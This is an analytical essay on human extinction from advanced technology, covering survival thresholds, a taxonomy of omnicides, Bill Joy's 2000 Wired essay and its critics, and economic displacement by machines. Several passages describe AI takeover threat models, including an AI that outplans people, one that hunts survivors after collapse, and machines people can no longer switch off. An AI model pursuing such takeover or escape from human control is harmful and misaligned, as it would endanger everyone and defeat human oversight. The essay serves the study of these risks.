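# Human extinction from advanced technology: the robot uprising, grey goo, engineered plagues and Bill Joy's warning

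## What has to happen for humanity to die out

Human extinction is the death of every living human. Scholars study both natural causes, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, and human-made ones. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) lists nuclear war, global warming, runaway artificial intelligence (AI) and accidents in physics experiments among the human-made causes. In popular culture, the familiar technological scenarios are robots that turn on the people who built them, microscopic machines that copy themselves until they have eaten the planet ("grey goo"), and a plague that escapes from a laboratory. In April 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy made a serious case for such fears in the magazine *Wired*, warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species.

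Popular versions of these scenarios tend to stop when the cities are burning or the hospitals are full, which is far short of extinction. Researchers who work on catastrophic risk use a fairly low threshold for a catastrophe. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives the example of several million deaths, which is less than a thousandth of the people now alive. A disaster a thousand times as deadly could still leave more than a billion survivors.

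### Three endpoints

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes that people conflate when they talk about the end of humanity.

Extinction is the strictest category because it requires that no member of *Homo sapiens* remains. An event that killed billions but spared a few villages would not count. Nor would one that left only people too old or too few to have children, until the last of them died.

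Civilisational collapse is the loss of the institutions and technology that support modern societies, with some people still alive. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied the link between collapse and extinction, defines it more precisely as nearly all the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, communications and government providing little or nothing at the same time for more than six months. Such a collapse can be temporary. Sienicki and Sienicki treat it as about as serious as extinction only if the survivors could never rebuild, and they point out that a long failure to recover does not prove that recovery is impossible.

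Disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the course of events, whether or not people survive. Humans could be numerous, healthy and rich while machines made every important decision and nobody had a realistic way to regain control.

Evidence for one endpoint is not evidence for another. Someone who shows that AI systems could come to run the world economy has made a case for disempowerment, but still has to explain why anybody would die. The endpoints also need not happen in sequence, since something that killed people fast enough could cause extinction without a collapse first.

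### The chain from cause to extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki set out a sequence of steps for disasters that begin with a hazard and spread. Something starts a hazardous process, which has effects in the physical world. The effects spread widely, attempts to stop them fail, and the result is a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Then whatever might have preserved or restored a human future also fails.

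For humanity to die out, a disaster must go on to reach the people it first missed, and anyone it never reaches must be unable to sustain a population. A laboratory plague, for example, would have to be created, escape, and spread faster than quarantines and vaccines could stop it. It would then have to reach remote islands, bunkers and uncontacted peoples, and a convincing account of its escape is not evidence that it could. Those it spared through luck or immunity would also have to dwindle to nothing.

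The Sienickis' paper is a conceptual preprint. It estimates no probabilities and tests none of the links, so its value lies in the bookkeeping it imposes. Part of that bookkeeping is an identity from elementary probability. Let *C* be a specified catastrophe and let *Q* be the chance that humanity avoids extinction if *C* happens. Then:

P(extinction) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(extinction without *C*)

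Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and that humanity would have a 99% chance of surviving it. The first term is then 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. Two people could agree on the probability of the catastrophe and still differ a hundredfold in their estimates of the probability of extinction, because they disagree about *Q*.

The second term is there because extinction need not involve a disaster. Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, calculate that humans could be extinct by 2394 if the present decline in birth rates continued. This is a weak forecast, because changes in custom, policy or medicine could alter the trend over more than three and a half centuries, but it does show that a species can die out without anyone being killed.

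### How many survivors would be enough

If a disaster kills a fraction *L* of a population *N*, then *N* × (1 − *L*) people survive. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a disaster that kills 99.99% of them leaves some 820,000, roughly the population of a large city. To leave only 3,000, it would have to kill 99.99996%, or all but about one person in every 2.7 million.

Population biologists use the *minimum viable population* to judge whether a group is large enough to survive. In a common definition, which *Biological Effects of Gamma-Ray Bursts* quotes, this is the smallest isolated population with a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years despite natural catastrophes and random changes in births, deaths, genes and environment. Falling below this threshold raises the risk of extinction but doesn't make it certain, and larger populations sometimes die out too.

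Baum and colleagues report proposed values for the minimum viable human population ranging from 150 to 40,000. Some of this wide range reflects ignorance, but much of it comes from researchers asking about different situations.

The lowest figures describe founders in good circumstances. Bands of perhaps 70 people may have first settled the Americas and Polynesia, and Baum and colleagues infer that 100 to 500 could suffice in a favourable setting such as a refuge stocked in advance. *World ships* (2020) compares estimates for the crew of a hypothetical starship. One is under 100 people, but it holds only if the crew obeys strict rules about who has children with whom. Smith, a researcher with a background in anthropology, wanted thousands, because an isolated population has no neighbours to fall back on when something goes wrong. Survivors of a global disaster would resemble Smith's travellers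 more than the disciplined crew, and they would have no supplies prepared for them.

Genetic estimates are higher. The conservation geneticist Franklin proposed in 1980 that a population needs an *effective size* of 50 to avoid the harms of inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep its ability to adapt. Effective size measures how fast a population loses genetic diversity, and it is usually far below the headcount because individuals do not contribute equally to the next generation. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites an average ratio of about one to ten across 102 species, so Franklin's 500 would require roughly 5,000 living individuals. The same paper cites a separate analysis of 102 vertebrate populations with a median requirement of 5,816 adults. Franklin's numbers are disputed. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size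 in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters, describes a proposal to double both of them, which other geneticists have resisted.

Figures from fish and otters apply only loosely to people, so the human past is a useful check. One case is the settlement of Sahul, the landmass that once joined New Guinea, Australia and Tasmania. *Early human settlement of Sahul was not an accident* gives about 1,300 people as the minimum needed to avoid dying out there, and *Papuan mitochondrial genomes and the settlement of Sahul* cites a modelled range of 1,300 to 1,550.

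A more dramatic case is much less certain. *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (2023) concluded from the genomes of 3,154 living people that human ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals some 930,000 years ago and stayed near that level for 117,000 years. *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans* (Cousins and Durvasula, 2025) found that a model with the bottleneck fits the data worse than one without it. *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and Di Vincenzo, 2026) defends the original result with simulations in which the original method recovers a known bottleneck and a rival method does not. Even if the bottleneck happened, our ancestors' survival offers limited reassurance, because lineages that shrank as far and died out left no descendants to sequence.

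Most of this evidence is compatible with the view of Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, who writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. But they would have to find each other. Baum and colleagues stress that the number of people close enough to have children together matters more than the worldwide total, so many small bunkers on different continents might do little to help the species recover. They also describe a slower extinction, in which a group just large enough to be genetically sound survives for generations on a remote island until a storm, a disease or a feud wipes it out.

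In the other direction, Rodriguez notes that some 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have paid for it in higher rates of several inherited diseases, yet their numbers grew rapidly. (Those 350 lived among larger functioning societies, which the survivors of a collapse would not.)

### Whether every group would die

Survivors would probably live in many separate groups, and extinction requires all of them to die out. Rodriguez calculates that if each of *n* groups has a probability *p* of dying out, and their fates are independent, the probability that all die out is *p* to the power of *n*. She assumes 8 million survivors and a very pessimistic *p* of 99%. The chance that everyone dies is then about 1 in 3,000 if the survivors form 800 groups of 10,000, and 45% if they form 80 groups of 100,000.

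The table applies her rule to a world of 8.2 billion people, assuming survivors live in groups of 1,000 and each group has the same 99% chance of failing.

| Share of humanity that dies at first | People left | Groups of 1,000 | Chance that every group then dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 8.2 million | 8,200 | effectively nil |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | 820 | about 1 in 3,800 |
| 99.999% | 82,000 | 82 | about 44% |
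| 99.9999% | 8,200 | 8 | about 92% |

The risk of extinction rises steeply over the last two rows. Rodriguez's best guess, based on history and interviews as well as arithmetic, is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. This agrees with the table, but the agreement depends on the value of *p*. If each group had a 90% chance of failing, all 82 groups in the third row would die in only about one case in 5,600.

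No one knows the right value. Rodriguez cites the Franklin expedition as evidence that capable people can starve when they lack local knowledge. More than 100 well-equipped explorers died in a part of the Arctic where Inuit had lived for millennia. But she also points out that one to two billion subsistence farmers already feed themselves. She calls her work a first step.

The assumption of independence matters more than *p*. Droughts, storms and local wars strike groups separately, which is why dispersal has protected the species so well. A planet-wide winter would strike every group at once, as would an adversary that searched for them. Vermeer accepts that a combination of engineered pathogens might approach 100% lethality, but regards communities that would isolate themselves as the main obstacle to extinction. In his account, an AI trying to cause extinction would have to keep acting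 after society had collapsed to kill the survivors. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that this is less of an obstacle than it seems, because once humans had permanently lost control, an AI could take as long as it liked. The reply assumes a lasting loss of control, which needs its own argument. If that assumption holds, though, the table no longer applies, because the same adversary threatens every group and their risks are no longer independent.

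### Five classes of killing

Routes to extinction also differ in who, if anyone, intends to kill. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses this difference to classify omnicides, its term for events that involve AI and kill all or almost all humans. If nobody intended to kill, the omnicide is unintended. Otherwise, it is classified by whether the killing was intended by a state, another institution such as a company, individuals, or the AI itself. A scenario that fits several classes goes into the earliest one in that order. An omnicide counts as intended even if the intention was to kill only some people, as when a war planned to be limited ends up killing nearly everyone.

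The same sorting works for technologies other than AI:

| Class | Routes that belong to it |
|---|---|
| Unintended | Displacement of people by a machine economy; grey goo released by accident; an escaped mirror organism (a hypothetical cell built from mirror images of life's usual molecules) |
| Intended by states | Nuclear war; escalation between armies of autonomous weapons; military use of engineered disease |
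| Intended by institutions | Armed conflict between robotics companies and governments; a pathogen that a company releases |
| Intended by individuals | A plague or a self-replicating machine that a small group builds and releases on purpose |
| Intended by AI | The robot uprising of film; takeover by an AI that plans better than people; deliberate heating of the planet by an AI |

Some of these categories are hard to tell apart. In Critch and Tsimerman's example of an unintended omnicide, machines take over the farmland and people starve. In their example of killing by AI, machines harvest living things, including people, for raw material. The machines need not hate people in either case, and a critic could fairly ask how much a death they foresee differs from one they intend.

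The scheme also covers events short of extinction, since "almost all" could leave several hundred thousand people alive. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately exclude extinction through falling births. They are right that humanity must avoid all five kinds of omnicide to survive, but doing so would not guarantee survival.

Who intends the killing affects whether the last survivors die, as well as how the killing starts. A government at war has no reason to pursue fishermen on a neutral island, and after an accident nobody is hunting survivors, so a war or an accident can cause extinction only by making the whole planet unliveable or leaving too few people to continue. A terrorist who wants everyone dead has a motive to hunt down the last survivors, but would probably lose the means as society fell apart. An AI that could maintain its own machines and power supply might keep both the motive and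 the means.

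## Bill Joy's argument that the future does not need us

In his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) brought displacement by machines, runaway nanomachines and engineered plagues together before a wide public. People listened partly because his record as an engineer made it hard for critics to dismiss him as an enemy of technology. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had led the design of an influential version of the Unix operating system. He later co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist when the article appeared. *Fortune* magazine had called him "The Edison of the Internet" (Dixon, 2000), and he had co-chaired a presidential advisory committee on information technology (Karin, 2000).

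### How the essay came about

Joy dates his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both spoke at a conference called Telecosm. Afterwards Joy was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument from a panel the two had shared. Kurzweil expected technology to accelerate until people became robots or merged with them. Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. (Joy's own case does not depend on who was right, since a machine could take over people's work, or kill them, without being aware of anything.)

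Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. It described a future that Kurzweil welcomed, but it also quoted a bleak passage about a world in which machines do all the work. Readers of the book learn only on the next page that the passage is by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy thought Kaczynski's actions were criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning. He began showing friends the passage, along with a similar one by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer whose scientific knowledge Joy respected more than anyone else's, told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

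Joy's worry about nanotechnology had a separate origin. He had admired Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, until physicists persuaded him that machines built atom by atom might not work soon, if ever. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made from individual molecules had become practical. Joy then reread Drexler's chapters on the dangers and found them more alarming than he remembered.

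Some early readers focused on Joy's quotation from the Unabomber. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (March 2000) attributed this to sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, and pointed out that Joy's main concern was destructive self-replication. The quotation and self-replication both matter to the essay, but they belong to different arguments, which Joy moves between without separating.

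### Two arguments under one title

One argument, which we can call the replacement argument, comes from Kaczynski and Moravec:

1. Computer scientists will build machines that do everything better than people can.
2. Machines will then do all the work, and people will leave more and more decisions to them because the machines decide better.
3. Either people will come to depend on the machines too heavily to switch them off, or a small elite will keep control and have no use for everyone else.
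4. People who have neither control nor any use to those in control will survive only if the machines or the elite provide for them.
5. Competition for resources, or a ruthless elite, could end that provision.

Humanity could therefore die out because it has become superfluous.

The other, the small-group argument, is mostly Joy's own:

1. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR, in his abbreviation) will yield products that copy themselves.
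2. Using these technologies destructively will take knowledge, but no rare materials or large facilities.
3. The knowledge will spread, because companies are pursuing it for profit and anyone can copy an idea.
4. Individuals and small groups will therefore be able to cause mass destruction, on purpose or by accident.
5. Some of them will.
6. Defences will come too late, or will be as dangerous as the things they defend against.

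So a catastrophe is likely, and could be final, unless people give up the most dangerous research. Joy leaves the fifth premise unstated. He quotes other people's estimates of the probability of extinction but gives none of his own.

Only the replacement argument supports the title, which implies that the world could run perfectly well without human beings. A plague kills people whom the world badly needs, such as farmers, nurses and power-station engineers, and losing them is part of what makes it a catastrophe. The two dangers are also independent, since a plague could happen without anyone building a machine cleverer than a person, and a machine economy could push people aside even if no terrorist ever got hold of anything dangerous.

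When the arguments are combined, evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for the other. Rapid progress in AI is relevant to whether machines will come to do all human work, but has little relevance to whether a lone biologist could start a pandemic. Likewise, an excellent system for catching bioterrorists would not help people whose labour had lost its value.

Neither argument is enough on its own to show that humans would go extinct. In one future that Kaczynski imagined, a kindly elite looks after everyone, and people lose power but live on as something like pets. Joy's model for an engineered disease is the plague in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, which he describes as killing "widely but selectively", so some people would survive. Of the disasters in the essay, only grey goo would by its nature kill everyone, because it would destroy the biosphere that people depend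 on.

### Knowledge-enabled mass destruction

Joy coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for mass killing that requires know-how but no rare materials or large facilities. He contrasts the GNR technologies with the nuclear, biological and chemical (NBC) weapons of the twentieth century:

| | NBC weapons | GNR technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Nuclear weapons needed raw materials that were effectively unavailable | Nothing rare |
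| Facilities | Biological and chemical programmes tended to need large-scale activity | Nothing large |
| Information | Governments guarded nuclear secrets closely | Knowledge circulates and anyone can copy it |
| Developers | Mostly military, in government laboratories | Almost entirely companies, for profit |
| Civil and military uses | Reasonably easy to separate in the nuclear case | Hard to separate |
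| Growth after release | A bomb explodes once | "one bot can become many" |

In the last row, thirty-three doublings turn one copy into more than eight billion, about one for every person alive, so a group too small to manufacture a large arsenal might need to make only the first weapon.

The factors in the other rows increase the number of people who could start a disaster. Joy doesn't calculate how this changes the risk. If *n* parties have the means, and each has an independent chance *p* of using them in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is one in a million. With ten governments, the yearly risk is about 1 in 100,000. With 100,000 individuals, each no more likely to act than a government, it is 9.5%. This shows why Joy feared what he called the "terrible empowerment of extreme individuals" more than any particular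 device.

Joy's contrast is sharpest for nuclear weapons. It is less clear for biological weapons, because infectious diseases already copy themselves. Joy expects the effort needed to make biological weapons to shrink, so that work that once required a state programme might one day require only a small laboratory. Even then, "knowledge alone" would be too strong, since a laboratory still needs equipment and skilled people.

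Robotics fits the pattern less well. The most capable AI systems of 2026 come from companies with enormous data centres, and a small group could not build equivalent systems even after reading all the published research. But a finished AI model is a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it.

### A million times the power by 2030

Joy predicted that by 2030 industry would probably be able to build large numbers of machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He wrote that this computing power seemed to make an intelligent robot possible by the same year.

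A millionfold increase in thirty years is very nearly twenty doublings, or one every 18 months. That is a common version of Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve exponentially. At that rate, a computer in October 2026 should be about 200,000 times as powerful as one from April 2000.

For the starting point, Dixon gives the speed of a personal computer in 2000 as about 1,000 megahertz, which he treats as a billion operations a second. Joy's target is then a million billion. The table sets this against current hardware, using Nvidia's published specifications for the two graphics processors:

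| Measure | Rate per second | Multiple of the 2000 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed of a fast desktop processor | About 6 billion cycles | 6 |
| GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers (32-bit arithmetic) | About 105 trillion operations | 105,000 |
| H100, a data-centre processor for AI (16-bit arithmetic) | About 990 trillion operations | 990,000 |
| Joy's target for 2030 | 1,000 trillion operations | 1,000,000 |

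The home graphics card is one doubling, or about 18 months, behind schedule. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022 and sold in very large numbers, nearly reached the target years early. It costs far more than a personal computer, but Joy said only that industry would build such machines in quantity. The comparison somewhat overstates his accuracy, because 16-bit arithmetic is less precise than 32-bit arithmetic and a processor in 2000 could perform several operations per cycle at its peak. A stricter baseline would cut the multiples to perhaps a quarter of those shown, but this is still a good forecast over so long a period.

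Joy was wrong about how computers would become so much faster. He expected individual molecules to replace transistors printed on silicon, and he thought this "molecular electronics" would become enormously lucrative by 2010. Chip makers stayed with silicon, and when they could no longer raise clock speeds much, they put thousands of simple processors side by side. Such a chip is fast only at work that divides into many small pieces. Training a neural network divides very well, but a program that has to take its steps in order has gained far less than a millionfold.

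### An intelligent robot by 2030

The robot forecast is harder to score because Joy said only that the outcome was "possible", and the date has not arrived. Its weak point in 2000 was the inference from fast computers to intelligent ones, which Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), attacked. In a reply excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he pointed out that chips could become faster without becoming smarter, let alone reproducing themselves. He was right logically, and Joy did not explain what the software would do with the extra speed. But the objection proved a poor guide to the next quarter of a century. Researchers found ways of training neural networks that turned additional computing power into better performance, and this work led to the language models of the 2020s.

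John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a Berkeley researcher, made stronger claims that have proved less accurate. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science had made almost no progress towards a machine that could match a young child at learning, language, common sense or dealing with other people. Language models now learn from huge quantities of text and converse fluently on most subjects, so the claim about language has failed, and the claim about learning largely has too. Common sense and social skills are more open to dispute.

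The sceptics' predictions held up better for physical robots, which have advanced more slowly than software. The step from an intelligent robot to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself is enormous, though Joy called it "only a small step". To reproduce without human help, robots would have to run the mines, refineries and chip factories needed to make their motors, batteries and chips. Copying their software takes minutes, but the copies can run only on hardware that people have already built.

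Joy had spent decades struggling to make software reliable and concluded that engineers tend to overestimate their design abilities. He took this as a reason to expect trouble from intelligent machines, but it is equally a reason to doubt that anyone would succeed in building them. His forecast is consistent with his experience only if engineers can build powerful machines that they cannot make dependable.

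### Is replicating software only a nuisance?

Joy, who had worked on computer networks for 25 years, wrote that a self-copying program could at worst disable a machine or take down a network or service. Replicators built with genetics, nanotechnology or robotics (GNR) could do substantial damage in the physical world.

Within weeks of the essay's publication, the "I love you" virus had spread from a student's computer in Manila to machines around the world. Brown and Duguid note that it relied more on social cunning than on technical skill, since it tempted people to open a message that seemed to come from an acquaintance. The virus still fits Joy's description of a nuisance, but later programs do not. Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, copied itself from computer to computer until it reached an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant, where it made centrifuges destroy themselves.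 In 2017 the WannaCry worm locked computers across Britain's National Health Service, and hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments and turned ambulances away.

Stuxnet is a clear counterexample to Joy's claim, because it wrecked machinery. WannaCry did only what Joy said such programs could do "at worst", but that worst case was mild only while little of importance relied on a network. By the time WannaCry spread, hospitals depended so heavily on their computers that a network failure threatened patients.

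This correction weakens Joy's distinction between harmless replication in computers and dangerous replication outside them, and so extends his worry to a technology he had exempted. But it also provides some evidence against that worry. People, some intending harm, have released self-replicating programs into a world full of machines to infect, and none of these programs came near to threatening a whole society. Part of the reason, according to Brown and Duguid, is that users can disconnect their machines, and the network that spreads a virus also carries the remedy and connects the people who trace its source. This is reassuring about past software but less so about biology, since nobody can disconnect a human body or send it a repair overnight.

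### Brown and Duguid's reply

The best-known reply to Joy came out within weeks of his essay. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused him of tunnel vision. They wrote that he saw a juggernaut but none of the controls on it, because he looked at technology in isolation from governments, courts, markets, professional bodies and protest movements. In their longer 2001 version, they call the underlying error technological determinism, the belief that a society's future can be predicted from its technology.

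Their main precedent is nuclear power. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would soon heat houses and drive cars. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century, but there were only about 100. Accidents, protests, regulation and treaties had almost stopped the technology's spread. Genetically modified food was meeting similar resistance as they wrote. The firm Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, and faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars after StarLink turned up in other crops.

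This is a strong objection to the replacement argument. Handing all work and all decisions to machines would take decades of choices by employers, voters and legislators, any of whom might choose otherwise. Joy, following Kaczynski, describes a drift in which nobody makes the decisive choice. Brown and Duguid are right that societies have sometimes noticed such a drift and stopped it.

The same precedents are much weaker against the small-group argument. Regulators could slow nuclear power because a reactor is large, expensive and impossible to hide, and consumers could punish Aventis because it wanted to sell them something. Joy's second premise is that the new weapons will need no such plant, and the people he fears aren't trying to sell anything. Brown and Duguid say that modern laboratories form networks whose members monitor one another, which makes a secret release harder. They concede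 in a note that people who cut themselves off from such networks, as Kaczynski did, can pose a significant threat, "though hardly to society as a whole". But Joy's question was whether such a person could threaten a whole society.

A second criticism concerns self-replication. Joy's fear resembles Thomas Malthus's argument, made at the end of the eighteenth century, that population grows geometrically and food only arithmetically. By Brown and Duguid's account, Malthus projected a population 256 times larger by 2000, with only nine times as much food. The population grew about sixfold, and food production kept pace. Replicators, they argue, likewise depend on their surroundings. An aquarium seaweed that had escaped into the Mediterranean was spreading rapidly because it had found a suitable sea floor and no predators, but it could not spread just anywhere. A virus that kills its hosts too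 efficiently runs out of them. People can also change the surroundings deliberately, as they did with sanitation and quarantine.

The point is persuasive for machines, which would have to find power and parts in a world that does not supply them. It is weaker for disease, because human bodies already provide suitable surroundings, and a disease that spreads before it kills need not run out of hosts until very late. Sanitation and quarantine have saved enormous numbers of people, but they worked against diseases that nobody had designed to defeat them.

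Brown and Duguid also complain that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial. One of their examples is a short protein fragment, cited by Joy, that can help assemble copies of itself. The biologist Stuart Kauffman, who wrote about the discovery in *Nature*, was unsure whether it was important or just a curiosity, and such a fragment is very far from a robot species. They also cite a vote at a robotics conference at MIT in 2000. Asked to rate from zero to five the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings, the experts collectively gave it a zero. That rating implies extraordinary confidence, since "eventually" sets no date, and the opinions of people who build robots are weak evidence for it.

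Brown and Duguid think Joy's alarm may help prevent what he predicts by stirring people to act, though they don't claim that society is safe. They call such warnings self-unfulfilling prophecies. This effect makes the small-group argument hard to test, because if no catastrophe comes, Joy may have been wrong or people may have listened to him.

### Other replies and later verdicts

In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, Toth-Fejel (2000) goes through the essay almost line by line and rejects most of the replacement argument's premises. He doubts that machines could do "all things" better than people, since nobody can precisely define all the things people do. He denies that dependence is inevitable, citing the Amish, who choose which technologies to live with. If researchers understood intelligence well enough to build it, he adds, they could also use that knowledge to improve their own. He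 objects most to calling people "superfluous", because doing so judges them by their work and ignores the worth they have simply by existing.

His examples refute a claim of inevitability by showing that alternatives exist, but they do not show that most people would choose them. The Amish, for instance, live within a larger economy and are protected by a state that uses the technologies they decline. The objection about human worth is a good reason not to abandon people whose labour has lost its value, but Joy's premise concerns what a ruthless elite or an indifferent machine would do, and the objection would not stop either.

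In *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, James Pethokoukis, who writes in favour of faster technological progress, judges Joy's essay by what has happened since. He finds that the nanomachines are still science fiction and that gene editing looks more promising than frightening. He says AI has only recently become powerful enough for a serious debate about whether the future will need us, "at least as workers". He concludes that Joy was not prescient, and reads the essay as a sign of how confident people were in 2000 that the technology boom would continue.

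That verdict concerns timing. Joy said that the breakthrough needed for molecular assemblers seemed likely within 20 years, and it did not come. But the premise that small groups could use such technologies if they existed could still be true. Pethokoukis also weakens his own test by suggesting that fears like Joy's may have helped to steer the United States' National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began in 2000, away from Drexler's kind of machine and towards coatings and fabrics. If so, the absence of nanomachines is partly an effect of the warning, much as Brown and Duguid had foreseen. Pethokoukis offers this only as a possibility, and the technical difficulty of building such machines may be enough to explain their absence.

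Joy campaigned for a while. In October 2000 Dixon counted at least one follow-up article or talk a week. Joy left Sun in 2003 and two years later became a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, where he invested in green energy. In 2000 the only realistic course he could see was to give up the dangerous technologies altogether, but his message had softened by the time he spoke at TED, a series of conferences for short public talks. *Bill Joy At TED* (Danaylov, 2010) sums up his later message as saying that we cannot choose the future but can steer it.

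## Extinction by displacement: a world that no longer needs people

Displacement could drive people extinct without anyone setting out to kill them. Machines would take over people's work, then their incomes and influence, and finally the land and energy that keep them alive. Joy drew this replacement argument from Theodore Kaczynski, whose version is about power, and Hans Moravec, whose version is about prices.

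### Kaczynski's two futures

Once machines do all the work, as Kaczynski's passage supposes, what follows depends on who makes the decisions.

If machines took control, Kaczynski expected people to hand over one decision after another because the machines got better results, rather than surrender power all at once or lose it in a coup. Eventually, running society would require decisions too complex for human beings to make, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". He declined to guess what would happen next, because nobody could know how such machines would behave.

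People can depend on machines and still control them. Shutting down the world's power grids tomorrow would kill enormous numbers of people, but engineers still decide how the grids run, and governments can replace the engineers. Growing dependence becomes inescapable only when people can no longer judge the machines' decisions or replace the machines piece by piece.

Kaczynski thought that if people kept control of the machines, that control would belong to a tiny elite with no use for anyone else. The elite might exterminate the masses if it were ruthless, or lower their birth rate until they died out if it were more humane. Neither outcome is human extinction, because the elite survives, unless it is too small to sustain itself. The elite would also risk losing control of machines that outperformed it at everything, including politics.

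### Moravec's robot industries

In Moravec's scenario, humans could die out without a ruthless elite. He wrote that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space, and drive their prices beyond human reach. People who could not afford necessities would be "squeezed out of existence".

Moravec did not think this future bleak. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) calls intelligent machines "children of our minds" and expects many of our descendants to transform themselves in the hope of becoming immortal. If everyone did so, *Homo sapiens* would disappear without anyone starving.

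Moravec's biological precedent is South America, which he says was once populated by marsupials, including pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. When the Isthmus of Panama rose, he says, slightly superior placental mammals from the north eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years.

The fossil record contradicts most of this account. Geologists usually date the completion of the land bridge to about three million years ago, and animals crossed in both directions over millions of years. South America's counterparts of deer were hoofed placental mammals. Some native hoofed animals, such as the rhinoceros-sized *Toxodon*, survived until roughly 12,000 years ago. The pouched predators were declining before the main wave of northern carnivores arrived. The sabre-toothed *Thylacosmilus*, a close relative of marsupials, probably died out before sabre-toothed cats reached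 South America. More than a hundred species of opossum still live in the Americas.

Native South American mammals suffered the heavier losses, and palaeontologists still debate how much competition, predation and climate contributed. But the case is poor evidence that a slightly better competitor quickly eliminates everything else. Moravec briefly mentions a stronger precedent, the effect of humans on other species. People have wiped out many animals by turning their habitats into farms, without wishing them harm, but they have also set land aside for animals that could never have paid for it.

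In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) expected robots to master perception and movement first, then human-level reasoning and natural language between 2030 and 2040. Language models came first instead, so displacement may reach offices before farms and building sites. In *Progress in Robotics*, a review of Moravec's book, Case (2000) had already doubted that robots would push people out of work from the bottom up. He saw computers replacing middle managers and skilled production workers, leaving jobs that were too complex to automate or too badly paid to be worth automating.

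### Why a job might not buy food

Case thought most workers might become unemployable "at any wage". Economists usually reply with the principle of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can do a thousand times as much engineering as a person but only ten times as much cleaning. Using the machine to clean would mean giving up a great deal of engineering, so its owner may gain by paying people to clean, even though they are worse at it.

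This explains why people could still find work, but it sets no lower limit on their wages. An employer will not pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same job. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue that once machines can do all essential work, people will find work only while they can compete with machines on price, and that eventually they won't be able to.

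A small example shows how this could lead to hunger. Suppose that, at the job where people compare best, one machine does the work of ten. Powering it takes a hundredth of a hectare of solar panels, enough for about a kilowatt around the clock. Feeding a person takes a fifth of a hectare, which is roughly the world's cropland per head. Let *h* be the yearly cost of the machine's hardware and *r* the yearly rent of a hectare. If we ignore all other costs:

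Highest wage = (*h* + 0.01*r*) ÷ 10

Cost of food = 0.2*r*

| | Expensive machines | Cheaper machines | Very cheap machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, per machine per year | $100,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Rent, per hectare per year | $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Highest yearly wage | about $10,000 | about $1,000 | $150 |
| Food for one person for a year | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Years of food that a year's wage buys | about 100 | about 1 | 0.015 |

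Everyone could have a job in all three columns, but in the last column a year's wage buys less than six days' food. If the hardware became free, a year's wage would buy a two-hundredth of a year's food, whatever the rent, because ten people need two hectares of land to grow their food, while the machine that replaces them needs a hundredth of a hectare.

A fall in population would not correct this. In Malthus's theory, deaths from hunger make labour scarce, so wages rise and the survivors can eat. In the example, competition from machines determines both the wage and the rent, and labour would not become scarce as people died because manufacturers can always build more machines.

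The most doubtful assumption is that land would become so scarce. A hectare of solar panels in a sunny place yields about a gigawatt-hour a year, so the world could generate all the electricity it now uses on some 30 million hectares, equal to about 2% of its cropland. Deserts would make better sites than farms. Machines would have to use around fifty times today's electricity before their panels covered an area equal to all the world's cropland.

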